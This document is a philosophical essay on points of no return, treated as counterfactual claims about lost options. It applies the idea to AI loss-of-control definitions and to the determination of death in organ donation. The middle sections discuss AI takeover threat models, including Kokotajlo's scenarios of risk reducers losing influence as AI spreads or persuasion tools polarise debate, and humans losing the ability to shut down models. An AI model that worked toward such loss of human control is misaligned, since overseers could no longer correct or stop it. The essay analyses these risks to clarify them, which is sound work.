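# Points of no return as counterfactual facts about lost options

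## What a point of no return is

A point of no return is the time after which a given agent has no option left that would avert a given outcome. People use the phrase for aircraft that have burned too much fuel to fly home, for diseases, ice sheets and wars, and lately for artificial intelligence. In each case the claim is about what would happen if someone tried to prevent the outcome. That makes it hard to check, because the person who most needs the answer may see the same things whether the claim is true or false.

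An example from John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) shows the difficulty. While a man is fast asleep, others carry him into a room with a person he longs to see and lock him in. He wakes, is glad of the company and stays. Locke thought nobody would doubt that the man stays voluntarily, though he is not free to leave. Locke's own purpose was to separate liberty from willing, since someone can want to do what he has no power to avoid doing.

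The man also neither knows nor believes that he cannot get out, because he arrived asleep, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke On Freedom* point out. In the same chapter as the man's case, Locke describes a prisoner whose chains are off and whose prison doors stand open, but who stays in because the night is dark, the weather is bad, or he has nowhere else to sleep. Locke calls this prisoner perfectly at liberty. The two men differ in what would happen if they tried the door, but someone watching them for an evening would see both stay indoors and could not detect the difference until one of them tried it.

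The man lost the option to leave when someone locked the door while he slept. He may discover this in the morning, or he may enjoy the company so much that he never tries the door.

### How to assess what would have happened

"If he tried the door, he would not get out" is a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen, or would have happened, if something were different. The name is slightly misleading, because the "if" clause can turn out to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of a speaker who says that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing now. The speaker may well mean this as evidence that Jones did take arsenic.

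Counterfactuals differ from ordinary "if" statements about the past. Given that somebody shot Kennedy, it is certain that if Oswald didn't do it, someone else did. That fact does not imply that if Oswald hadn't done it, someone else would have, which is probably false if Oswald acted alone. Similarly, a complete film of Locke's man's evening would show that he stayed but not whether he could have left.

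In the late 1960s and the 1970s, the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard account of how to assess such statements. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. Kment's *Counterfactuals and Explanation* describes the received view, on which "if p had been the case, q would have been the case" is true if and only if q holds in all the worlds closest to the actual one among those where p is true. Veltman's *Notes Counterfactuals* describes the closest worlds as those that make the condition true and "in other respects differ minimally" from the actual world.

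To apply the procedure to Locke's man, we suppose that he gets up and turns the handle, and we keep everything else the same, including the lock, the walls and the key in a pocket outside. In every such situation he stays in the room, so he would fail if he tried to leave. In other possible situations the door opens, for instance because his captors forgot to lock it. Those don't count, because they depart from the facts more than the supposition requires.

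Adding a condition to a counterfactual can change whether it is true. In Veltman's example, sugar would have improved the coffee, but it does not follow that sugar and diesel oil would have. Likewise, the man would fail if he tried the handle, but he might succeed if he tried it while a friend stood outside with a key. The claim "He can't get out" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies by what means.

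A harder problem is deciding which facts to hold fixed. It seems that an unlit match would have lit if somebody had struck it, but only given oxygen, a dry match head, little wind and other conditions that are hard to list in full. The philosopher Nelson Goodman noticed in 1947 that we can't hold all the actual facts fixed, since one of them is that the match stayed unlit. Holding fixed only the facts that would still obtain if someone struck the match doesn't help either, because that uses another counterfactual to explain the first. Most theorists now appeal to context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Quine's example of Caesar in command in the Korean War. He would have used the atom bomb if the conversation is about his brutality, or catapults if it is about his weapons. Theorists also disagree about which similarities matter most, and Kment offers counterexamples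 to Lewis's own ranking.

Two people can agree on the current state of an overfished stock and still disagree about whether it can recover, because one holds present fishing policy fixed and the other does not. They are assessing different counterfactuals. It helps if each writes down what they are holding fixed, and doing so takes little effort.

### Dispositions, abilities and opportunities

A wine glass is fragile even if it sits safely in a cupboard for fifty years. Its fragility is a disposition, a property that consists in how a thing would respond to some condition. On the simple analysis, saying that the glass is disposed to break when dropped means that it would break if someone dropped it. A lock also has a disposition, as does an emergency brake that has never been used. Philosophers dispute the simple analysis, partly because a test can interfere with the disposition it tests,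 but even those who reject it accept that they must explain why dispositions and counterfactuals are closely connected.

Ability can also be analyzed counterfactually. According to a proposal that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to David Hume and G. E. Moore, a person is able to do something if and only if they would succeed if they tried. On this view, you can stop reading to make tea because you would succeed if you tried, but you can't teleport to Jupiter because you would fail.

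This proposal has also drawn counterexamples, and a small change to Locke's story gives one. Suppose the captors forget to turn the key. The man would get out if he tried the door, but he can't try it while he is asleep. A usable definition therefore needs two conditions. An option is *open* if the agent can try it and would probably succeed if they did, and otherwise it is *lost*. An *option* is something that a named agent could do, by named means and by a stated time, to bring about a stated result.

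What an agent can do depends on both ability and opportunity. Ability, in the narrow sense used here, is what the agent's own make-up allows, and opportunity is what the surroundings allow. Locke's man in the locked room has working legs and knows how doors work, so he lacks only the opportunity to leave. Locke then describes a paralysed man who is content to sit still. In an unlocked room, he would have the opportunity to leave but not the ability. Either man could be unaware of what he lacks.

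Either lack is enough to close an option, but the remedies differ. A locksmith can help the man stopped by a locked door, but not the paralysed man. An organisation that still has the password to a machine but has lost everyone who understood the machine is like the paralysed man. If it has lost the password but kept the staff, it is like the man at the locked door.

### The last adequate option

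For a given agent and outcome, the point of no return is the last moment at which the agent has an option that would avert the outcome.

It follows that losing one option, even the best one, is not enough to pass a point of no return. A boat whose engine has died above a waterfall may still have an anchor. But the remaining options must be adequate, and an anchor on too short a rope isn't. Whether a point of no return has passed also depends on whose options we mean. In Locke's example, the captors can open the door that the man inside can't. "Nobody can stop it" is a much stronger claim than "he can't stop it", and evidence for the weaker claim often gives only slight support to the stronger one. Waiting can also be an option. If the captors bring breakfast at eight and the man could slip past them then, at midnight he still has a chance to escape, even though the door is locked.

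The boat also shows why a point of no return is a different kind of thing from an observable state. The crew can measure their distance from the falls to the metre, but whether they can still reach the bank also depends on the current, the engine's power and whether the engine will start. At three hundred metres, a rowing boat may be beyond saving while a motorboat still has minutes to act. If the motorboat's fuel line split an hour ago and it carries neither oars nor an anchor, it may have passed its point of no return then, at a distance that would normally be safe. Similarly, a temperature or any other reading can be excellent evidence that an option has gone, but only when combined with a premise about what the agent could still do at that reading.

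The point of no return also differs from the catastrophe. The boat goes over the edge later, and until then it may float along much as it did before. There may be no catastrophe at all, as when Locke's man loses an option and has a pleasant evening. Someone who dates the loss by the harm will tend to date it late, and will think there was still time to act after it was too late to do anything useful.

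### Definitions in use for AI

Writers on AI risk arrived at a definition of this kind for practical reasons. In his 2020 essay *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, was thinking about career plans. Someone whose plan takes fifteen years to produce results wants to know whether that will be too late. Kokotajlo argued that the deadline is the date on which people working to reduce the risk "lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk", not the day on which AI systems hold political control of the world. That date could fall years before superhuman systems are in use, and he sketched three scenarios in which it comes while humans are still nominally in charge.

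He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord in support. For existential risks (threats to humanity's whole future), Ord recommended attending to "the time when you can do something about it" rather than the time of the event. His example was climate change, whose effects lag so far behind their causes that the decisive moment may pass long before the damage occurs.

Kokotajlo uses more than one standard, though. His conclusion treats three dates as the same: when it is too late to change direction, when the risk reducers have significantly less influence than they used to, and the point of no return. These dates can differ, since a group might lose nine-tenths of its influence and still have one option that would work. He allows that influence may decline over several years and may already be declining. If so, a long time could pass between losing much of that influence and running out of options,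 and most of what a planner wants to know concerns that period.

Official definitions are also about ability. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, in the text hosted at *AI Act Documents*, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess. It describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which concerns what people could do with a model if they tried. The definition doesn't require the loss to be permanent, so a temporary loss would seem to qualify. The Code's "loss of control" is therefore broader than a point of no return.

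The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines control in its glossary as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes halting it. Its main definition of a loss of control scenario is one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Only the impossible case is a point of no return, because an extremely costly option is still an option, whether or not anyone would take it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its scheme for responding to such incidents on this distinction, and treats the impossible cases as locked in indefinitely.

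The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a different test, "no clear path to regaining control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the same words from the 2025 edition, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also uses them. A clear path is one that people can see, so this test is not just a weaker version of "impossible". There may be a way back that nobody has found, and people may see a way back that doesn't exist, as Locke's man does when he thinks he can leave through a locked door. A judge who asks only whether anyone can see a way back will therefore sometimes give up while recovery is still possible, or relax when it isn't.

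*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to say what people lose when they lose control. It makes the fair complaint that much of the literature discusses the loss without first saying what control is. It defines control as the ability to choose goals and then reliably reach them, where a goal counts only if it is within plausible reach and would not come about anyway. Nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun will rise whatever anybody does. A lottery winner who didn't cheat was not in control either, because she had no reliable way to win.

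Other definitions tend to concern whether humans can constrain an AI system, whereas Chin and colleagues ask whether people can still get what they care about, such as a steady supply of food. On their view, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it, and the potential for such losses is not new. If every failure to reach a goal reliably is some loss of control, though, the phrase by itself conveys little about how bad things are or whether they can be repaired. They accept that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, and they leave it to whoever sets the goal to decide how reliable is reliable enough. Their definition also includes a kind of loss that the others overlook, in which a group that can no longer agree on goals, or revise them, may fail to use an option it still has.

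They also mention the sceptical view that humans never controlled AI and so cannot lose control of it. This is a poor argument for complacency, but anyone who says that people have lost an option should indeed be able to name a time when they had it.

### Questions for a judge of such a claim

Someone deciding whether an option is still open, or when it was lost, needs to answer the following questions roughly in this order, because the later ones have no definite answer until the earlier ones do.

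1. Which option is at issue: who would act, by what means, by what time, and to bring about what result?
2. Does "irreversible" mean that the outcome cannot be reversed, or only that it will not be?
3. What would the loss of the option consist in, given that nothing need look different when it happens?
4. If somebody has tried the option, what did the attempt show?
5. If nobody has tried it, or not for some time, how long can people go on relying on it?
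6. Where the option is to shut down an AI system, can named people still stop that system, by given means and within a given time?
7. How much of all this can anyone know, before the option has gone or afterwards?

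## Stating which option is meant

Suppose two people on a bridge are watching the boat drift towards the falls. One says that the crew can still save themselves, and the other says that they can't. Before anyone measures the current, it's worth finding out whether the two disagree at all. A complete claim that an option is open has six parts, given here with the boat as the example:

- the agent, meaning the person or group who would act: the two people in the boat
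- the action: bringing the boat to the bank
- the means: the oars
- the deadline: before the boat passes under the bridge
- the outcome to be averted: the crew going over the falls
- the chance of success that counts as enough: one in two

If the watchers don't specify the agent, one may be including a fisherman on the bank who has a rope. If they don't specify the means, one may be thinking of the oars and the other of the engine, which has died. They may have different deadlines in mind, because only one knows about the rocks above the falls. If they don't specify the action, one may be allowing for the crew to jump out and swim. If they don't specify the outcome, one may be worrying about the crew and the other about the boat.

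Even if the watchers agree on all of that and agree that the crew have a one-in-five chance of reaching the bank, they may still argue because one calls that a chance and the other calls it hopeless. The definition of an open option requires only that trying would "probably" succeed, and the sixth part of the claim replaces that word with a number. A closer look at the boat wouldn't settle any of these arguments, since the watchers don't disagree about it.

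### The facts behind "can"

David Lewis's *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976) explains why such arguments arise. It argues that "can" means "is compatible with certain facts", and that the context often doesn't settle which facts. Lewis could speak Finnish in the sense that, unlike an ape, he had a suitable larynx and nervous system. But he couldn't in the sense that matters to someone who needs an interpreter, because he had never learned the language. Taking more facts into account can turn "can" into "can't" but never the reverse, so someone who wants to call an option lost can usually do so by adding facts.

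Lewis's main example is a time traveller, Tim, who goes back to 1921 to shoot his grandfather. Tim has a good rifle, plenty of practice and a clear shot at twenty yards. Given those facts, he can do it. But Grandfather died in his bed in 1957, and given that fact, Tim can't. Lewis thought both statements were true, and that a speaker may choose either set of facts but mustn't waver between them. The same goes for a fisheries minister, who can close a fishery given her legal powers but can't given that her coalition would collapse the next day.

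Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, sets out some of the account's problems. The fact that Donald Trump is President is logically compatible with Garrett speaking Finnish, but it would be absurd to conclude that Garrett can speak Finnish relative to that fact, so the facts on the list have to be relevant. Garrett also reports a complaint by the philosopher James Van Cleve about a man threatened by a crocodile. If every list of facts is as good as any other, the man can escape relative to some facts and can't relative to others, and there is no further answer to whether he can escape.

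Van Cleve's complaint is a good objection to a theory that treats all lists alike. But the man facing the crocodile has a reason to prefer one list, because he has to decide what to do. He should hold fixed the present facts that he can't change before the deadline, such as the crocodile's speed and his own bad ankle. He shouldn't hold fixed whether he will run, since that is what he is deciding. This rule also explains why the list depends on the agent. A company's refusal to stop a project is fixed for a customer, but the company's board can change it at the next meeting.

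Facts about the future don't belong on the list either. Garrett imagines a garden gate that stood open all day on 1 May 1921. Tim walked past it and had everything he needed to close it. Nobody closed it, but Garrett denies that there is any sense in which Tim couldn't have. Lewis agreed that we don't ordinarily count such facts, and accused fatalists of disguising them as facts of another kind. People make the fatalist's mistake about politics when they say that a measure can't be done because no government will ever accept it. Their forecast may be right, but it supports the "can't" only if it rests on something that would stop a government that tried, such as another country's veto.

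### When the agent cannot choose

According to the conditional analysis of ability, a proposal associated with Hume and Moore, you can do something if you would succeed if you chose to. It gives the right answer in most ordinary cases. In 1968 Keith Lehrer published an objection to it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Someone offers him a bowl of sweets containing small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would, so the conditional analysis implies that he can. But he can't choose to, and so, Lehrer says, he is "utterly unable to touch one".

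A second objection concerns a good golfer who misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so it is false that she would have succeeded if she had tried, but presumably she was able to make the putt. One response is to consider more than one attempt. On Romy Jaster's view, as simplified in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone is able to do something if they succeed in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to do it. What proportion is sufficient remains open, so a claim about an option needs its sixth part.

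*Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) keeps the conditional but changes what the agent tries. On this view, John can swim across the river if there is some "practically available action" such that he swims across if he tries to do it. Lehrer's sufferer isn't a counterexample if choosing a red sweet isn't practically available to him. But the paper doesn't explain availability in other terms, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the proposal incomplete as a theory of ability. Someone judging a particular option doesn't need the full theory. They can ask whether anything would prevent this agent from starting and, separately, how likely the agent would be to succeed.

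Availability needs some limit, though. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay observed that, in an extreme sense, people could always sit down at a computer and type in the program for a safe AI. If that counted as an option, nobody would ever pass a point of no return. But nobody knows which keys to press. Similarly, a thief can dial any of a safe's million combinations, including the one that opens it, but he can only guess, with a one-in-a-million chance of being right. It helps to describe the means as the agent would carry them out, using what the agent knows or could find out by the deadline. A man who hasn't noticed a back door can still leave by it if he would find it by looking around.

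### Measures that nobody can get adopted

A group can be in the position of Lehrer's sufferer. Suppose ten countries fish the same stock, which would recover if all ten stopped for five years. Each refuses to stop before the others do, and no court or treaty can bind them. A biologist says the stock can still recover, and a diplomat says it can't. The biologist is holding fixed the number of fish and how fast they breed. The diplomat is also holding fixed how the ten governments make decisions. The option is open relative to the biologist's facts but lost relative to the diplomat's larger set.

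Naming the agent makes this easier to deal with. If the agent is the ten countries together, it fails the first condition for an open option, because it has no way to try. If the agent is one country's minister, her option is to persuade the other nine to sign by a certain date and then rely on the closure. Both steps have to work, so if she has a 10% chance of getting the signatures and the closure would then have an 80% chance of restoring the stock, her overall chance is 8%. Making the closure certain to work would raise this only to 10%, while raising the chance of agreement to 50% would raise it to 40%. People who ask only whether a measure would work tend to spend their effort on improving the measure rather than on getting it agreed.

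*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction for AI between technical and institutional control. Technical control concerns whether people can monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. Institutional control depends on technical control, since authority to stop a system is useless if the system can't be stopped. But technical control gives little protection if everyone who could use it lacks the authority or hears about the problem too late. In the terms used here, an attempt would fail without technical control, and nobody is in a position to make one without institutional control.

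Rosenbacke and colleagues also point out that different groups have the ability to build AI systems, the ability to check them, and the authority to stop them. Companies build the systems and decide what to do with them, while independent evaluators can inspect them and give warnings but can't stop anything. A company can slow its own work, but if it pauses alone, it could lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. So "a company can slow down" may be true even though no company can slow the whole field, and only slowing the field would avert an outcome that any one of the companies could cause.

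Somebody may still be able to get such a measure adopted. Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves give an example of rivals checking each other, the 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. In September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic committed his company to giving outside evaluators permanent access, Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. This shows that one company's actions can change what another is willing to do. It is only weak evidence that one company could bring about a general slowdown, because the commitment concerned inspection and didn't slow anything down. An estimate of whether others would agree should therefore consider what they would do if somebody went first.

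### Kokotajlo's three scenarios

Kokotajlo's scenarios illustrate these differences. In them, the people working to reduce AI risk run out of options while humans are still nominally in charge.

In the first case, someone has built AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that acts on its own and exceeds human abilities) but still keeps it isolated. Nobody knows how to align it, or make its aims match what people intend. Other groups will soon build and release their own, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. The people who built the isolated system have lost the time they needed to persuade the others. They haven't lost the technical means to make AGI safe, because they never had them. If persuading the other groups takes two years and those groups will be ready in six months, the last moment to start was eighteen months ago. They may still have full control of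 their own system, but leaving it switched off won't stop anyone else from releasing one.

In the second scenario, no system is superhuman, but many weaker ones have spread through the economy, and their capabilities are improving much faster than the methods for making them safe. So much money depends on them that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow progress or to keep AI out of positions of power. The main loss is political agreement, since a slowdown would presumably still help if governments imposed one. In Kokotajlo's description, the people trying to reduce AI risk wish they had done more research earlier, or had built a political movement while opposition was lower. These options were lost for different reasons, the research because too little time remained and the movement because opposition had grown, and the scenario doesn't imply that both were lost in the same year.

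In the third scenario, AI is not very capable except at persuasion. Persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that the risk reducers have no hope of getting governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously. Weak systems should be easy to restrict, so the technical options are better than in the other scenarios, but the risk reducers have lost any way to get people to agree to the restrictions. Kokotajlo adds a variant in which the risk reducers' own community has fallen apart, or has become worse at finding the truth and making good plans. In that case the agent has lost its own ability, and no change in public opinion would restore it. Someone who monitored only what AI systems can do would probably miss the third scenario and most of the second.

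These are sketches, not forecasts, and each one assumes that the option is lost, which is the hardest part to establish. Kokotajlo stipulates that there is "no way to oppose" the AGI, "too much political opposition" or "no hope". An observer in the middle of such events would have to work out whether that was true. Political opposition that looks immovable, for example, might not survive a serious accident a month later.

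### Losing one option and losing them all

"The crew can reach the bank" is true if at least one thing they could do would get them there. "The crew can't reach the bank" is therefore the claim that nothing they could do would get them there. Mandelkern and colleagues hold that this follows from what "can" and "cannot" mean.

This can be put more exactly. Take an agent and an outcome to be averted. For any course of action x, let C(x, t) be the agent's chance of averting the outcome by starting x at time t, and let p be the chance that counts as enough. Then:

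- an adequate option is open at t if C(x, t) ≥ p for at least one x that the agent can start at t;
- no adequate option is open at t if C(x, t) < p for every x that the agent can start at t.

The point of no return is the last time at which the first of these holds.

Suppose the crew would have a 60% chance with the anchor and a 20% chance with the oars, and p is 50%. If the oars float away, the crew have lost an option, but they haven't passed the point of no return. If the anchor rope snaps instead, they have passed it, although they still have the oars and should row.

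A course of action can also combine several attempts. If one method has a 40% chance of working and another has a 30% chance, neither is adequate alone. But if there is time to try both, and the failure of one doesn't affect the other, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.6 × 0.7), or 58%. So the fact that each option is inadequate alone doesn't mean that no adequate course of action is left.

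The claim that no option would work covers every option, so a single failure can't prove it. If the engine won't start, that shows at most that the engine was no use, and it may not show even that, because an attempt can fail for reasons that wouldn't recur. But if the crew reach the bank at noon, their success disproves any claim that they had no chance by eleven.

The words "at all" matter here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Anthony Kenny on a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and can't repeat it. One lucky success refutes the claim that the chance was zero, but not the claim that it was below 50%. Refuting the second claim takes several successes, or one that we could have expected.

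One way to show that every adequate option has gone is to check everything the agent could do, which is feasible in a small boat with three pieces of equipment but hardly ever for a government. A better way, when possible, is to find something that every option requires and show that the agent lacks it. For example, a pilot who wants to know whether she can still fly home can work out the fuel needed for the shortest route with the wind behind her. If she has less than that, she has ruled out every route. Political arguments rarely have such a strong premise, so someone who says that nobody can stop a technology usually has good evidence about only a few obvious options.

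### Putting a date on a gradual loss

Several readers of Kokotajlo's essay objected that talk of a point of no return makes a long decline in influence look like a single event. One of them compared the decline to a falling ball. When it becomes too late to catch the ball depends on what we are catching it with. A one-kilogram ball gains 9.8 units of momentum (kilogram-metres per second) each second. A net that holds up to 9.8 units can stop the ball up to one second after its release, and a net twice as strong can stop it up to two seconds after. Because the point of no return depends on the net's strength, using that point to decide how strong a net to buy would be circular.

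The reader was right about the circularity. Someone choosing between nets needs to know the deadline for each net, not a single deadline for the ball. But each net has a definite deadline, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A claim about a point of no return is therefore definite once it names the means, which the question about the ball didn't do.

Fading influence, which Kokotajlo allows for, is harder to deal with, but the sixth part of the claim helps. Suppose a group's best available plan has a 90% chance of averting some outcome if they start now, and this chance falls by ten percentage points with each year of delay, reaching zero in year 9. The point of no return is year 4 if a 50% chance counts as enough, and year 8 if a 10% chance does. Two people who accept these figures can therefore give dates four years apart, and each date is exact once they state their threshold.

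Nothing special happens in year 4, so the readers' point was valid. Year 4 is the point of no return at the 50% threshold, but a group that starts in year 6 still has a 30% chance of averting the outcome. With any threshold above zero, passing the point of no return means that the chance of averting the outcome has fallen below the threshold, not that the outcome is certain.

How much the choice of threshold matters depends on how fast the chance falls. If it dropped from 90% to 5% in one month, for example when a rival released a product, both thresholds would give the same month, and it would be natural to speak of an event. If it fell by one point a year, the two dates would be forty years apart, and a single date would leave out most of what a planner needs to know. It is then better to describe the whole decline, or at least to give two dates with their thresholds.

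A threshold can also be relative, in which case it needs a baseline. Kokotajlo writes of having "significantly less influence" than "we used to". If that means half as much, someone who counts from the start, when the chance is 90%, will put the date halfway through year 4, when the chance has fallen to 45%. Someone who starts counting in year 4, when the chance is 50%, will put the date two and a half years later, when it is 25%. If each new arrival counts from the day they join, the date keeps moving later and is never reached.

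Another reader suggested that, if nobody can align AI, the point of no return was 1837, because Charles Babbage, who designed an early mechanical computer, could have kept quiet about it. This is easier to understand in terms of the six parts, where the agent is Babbage, the action is silence, and the deadline is 1837. His chance of averting AI was surely tiny, since other people would probably have thought of computers later. Even if his chance had been large, people alive now could not learn from the claim what they can still do.

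A group can choose a threshold on principle by comparing the cost of an attempt with the value of success. Suppose an attempt costs half as much as success would be worth, and the group bears this cost whether or not the attempt works. On a simple expected-value calculation, the attempt is worth making as long as the chance of success is at least 50%, which in the example means until year 4. If the attempt costs only a tenth as much as success would be worth, a 10% chance is enough, and the attempt is worth making until year 8. Reducing the cost from a half to a tenth, with the same chance of success, therefore gives the group four more years in which an attempt is worthwhile.

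## Choosing between "cannot be reversed" and "will not be reversed"

People who call an outcome irreversible may mean that nobody can reverse it, or only that nobody will. In this report, an outcome is *permanent* if it will not be reversed and *irreversible* if it cannot be. Every irreversible outcome is therefore permanent, but many permanent outcomes are reversible. For example, a light in an abandoned house may stay off for good, although anyone who walked in could switch it on.

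Doctors, lawyers and philosophers have argued about this difference for more than thirty years because of the legal definition of death. In 1981 a US presidential commission proposed that a person is dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the brain, and most statutes on death now require irreversible loss. Surgeons who want to transplant a person's organs need to know whether the loss was already irreversible at 4:10 or only at 4:30, though nobody needs to know this when someone dies at home of old age.

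### Organ donation minutes after the heart stops

*Donation after cardiocirculatory death* (Joffe, Carcillo and colleagues, 2011) describes the usual sequence. A very ill patient, or someone acting for the patient, decides to stop life support and then agrees to donation. Doctors withdraw life support and wait. If circulation stops within an hour or two, they wait another two to ten minutes and declare death, and surgeons start removing the organs at once. Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) might still restart circulation in some of these patients, but nobody will try it, because the plan of care rules it out.

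The surgeons must follow the dead donor rule, which forbids removing a person's vital organs before that person is dead. The philosopher Don Marquis describes the resulting conflict in *Are DCD Donors Dead?* (2010). The surgeons must start as soon as possible after the heart stops, but not before the donor is dead. Waiting longer than five minutes can damage the organs, according to *Recovery of transplantable organs after cardiac or circulatory death*.

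New England Donor Services' *Ethical Issues in DCDD* (2016) lists three ways to show that circulation cannot return: trying CPR and failing, though even this may not be enough; waiting for late signs of death such as rigor mortis; or waiting more than an hour at normal body temperature. It calls each unnecessary and undesirable. The first would impose a treatment the patient had refused, and the other two would leave the organs without blood for far too long. Doctors therefore rely on the weaker claim that circulation will not return.

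### Four readings of one word

Suppose a patient's heart stopped five minutes ago, and the only thing that could restore her circulation is a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body and pumps it back in. Such machines exist, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* uses one to show how many meanings "cannot" may have in a hospital. The table shows whether the same patient's loss of circulation is irreversible in four situations, on four readings of "irreversible".

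| Reading of "irreversible" | Nobody has invented the machine yet | The nearest machine is too far away | The machine is here, but she has refused it | Doctors use the machine and it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No possible means could reverse it | No | No | No | No |
| No means existing anywhere could | Yes | No | No | No |
| No means available here could | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nobody will in fact reverse it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

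Each reading is weaker than the one above it, so a loss can satisfy the lower readings sooner. Two doctors using different readings may therefore disagree about when the loss became irreversible, even if they agree about everything in the patient's body. Only the first reading gives the same answer in all four situations. The second depends on what people have invented, the third also on where the patient is, and the fourth also on what people decide to do.

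### The argument over the legal definition

In *The reversibility of death*, Cole (1992) argued that the irreversibility condition is ambiguous, that it has unacceptable consequences on any plausible reading, and that it isn't part of the ordinary concept of death. He objected that recent medical definitions try to combine the advantages of two readings. Doctors can more easily be certain that a loss is irreversible in a weak sense, but only a strong sense frees them from any obligation to the patient, since nobody has a duty to do the impossible. A company makes the same mistake if it establishes that it won't reopen a factory and then tells the workers that it can't.

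In *Reversibility and death*, a reply in the same issue of the journal, David Lamb (1992) argued that medicine is right to treat death as irreversible and that this agrees with ordinary ideas of death. Ordinary speech gives both Cole and Lamb some support. Cole could point out that we call a car's engine dead even when a mechanic may get it running again. But if someone revives after a doctor has pronounced them dead, we say that the doctor made a mistake, as Joffe (2007) points out in *The ethics of donation and transplantation*. We don't say that the person was dead for a while, so the way we speak about people favours Lamb.

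The next exchange concerned a protocol at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, where doctors declared donors dead after two minutes without circulation. In *Statutory Definitions of Death and the Management of Terminally Ill Patients*, Cole called the legal definition excessively demanding. He defended the protocol against the moral charge of vivisection, but not against the legal one. In *The Irreversibility of Death*, Tomlinson (1993) thought the protocol did meet the requirement of irreversibility, because "irreversible" is best understood here as an ethical term. On this view, doctors can't resuscitate a patient who has refused resuscitation, in the same sense that an honest cashier can't take money from the till. The patient is irreversibly dead "even though resuscitation by medical means is still possible".

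Marquis, as Joffe and colleagues report, objected that reversibility is a disposition, like fragility. It would be wrong to smash someone's fine china, but that doesn't make the china less fragile. He also thought that doctors' duties to a patient change because the patient has died, so a change in their duties can't be what makes the patient dead. Den Hartogh (2019), in *When are you dead enough to be a donor?*, adds the case of two women in the same physiological state, one of whom is pregnant, so that her doctors have good reason to go on ventilating her. On the ethical reading, the pregnant woman is alive and the other is dead. These objections seem decisive against the ethical reading, but they don't show that the doctors should have tried to resuscitate anyone, because a patient's refusal is a good reason not to try, whether or not she is already dead.

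The neurologist James Bernat defended donation while distinguishing "irreversible" from "permanent". In *How the distinction between "irreversible" and "permanent" illuminates circulatory-respiratory death determination* (2010), he argued that doctors rightly test only for permanent loss. Once circulation will neither restart by itself nor be restarted by doctors, irreversible loss follows quickly and inevitably. Permanence is therefore "a perfect surrogate indicator" for irreversibility, and using it allows an earlier declaration of death.

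Bernat's argument shows that the patient will soon be in an irreversible state, not that she is in one now. His indicator gets the outcome right but may get the date wrong by several minutes, and surgeons start work during those minutes. Anyone trying to date a point of no return has the same difficulty. The argument also depends on how quickly organs deteriorate without blood. The light in the abandoned house may still work after nobody has touched the switch for ten years. Evidence that nobody will use an option is little help in working out when it will disappear, unless we also know what is destroying it and how fast.

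Bernat's reply to another objection shows why it's important to say which function has been lost. Surgeons had transplanted hearts from infants declared dead after their circulation stopped, and the hearts beat again in other infants. Robert Veatch, a bioethicist, argued that the donors' loss of heart function had therefore not been irreversible and that the declarations of death were invalid. In *The Debate over Death Determination in DCD*, Bernat answered that the relevant function was the donors' circulation, not their heart function, and that their circulation never resumed.

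Ari Joffe, a paediatrician in Alberta, has argued since 2007 that such donors are not dead. He and his colleagues say that others have mistaken the donor's almost certain prognosis of death for a diagnosis. They ask whether a drowning man is dead because no one will swim out to save him. They also use a case from the doctor Robert Truog, in which three patients are in the same physiological state. One is a donor, one is receiving CPR, and one is a donor whose parents change their minds after five minutes and demand resuscitation. If "irreversible" means "permanent", the first is dead and the other two are alive.

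Marquis shows how someone could abuse this reading. In his story, Joe has a heart attack next to Fred, a doctor who could save him but refuses because Joe is a rival. On this reading, Joe's loss of circulation was permanent from the moment he collapsed, since nobody will revive him. Fred can then use the result of his own refusal to excuse it, by saying that he had no duty to resuscitate a corpse. *Death, unity, and the brain* similarly objects that a test for permanence becomes self-fulfilling when nobody is going to intervene.

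Joffe makes the stronger argument about what "irreversible" means. *DCDD Donors Are Not Dead* (2018) adds that an international definition replaced the word with "permanent", arguably so that donation could comply with the dead donor rule. But an argument about meaning can't establish how many donors doctors could have revived.

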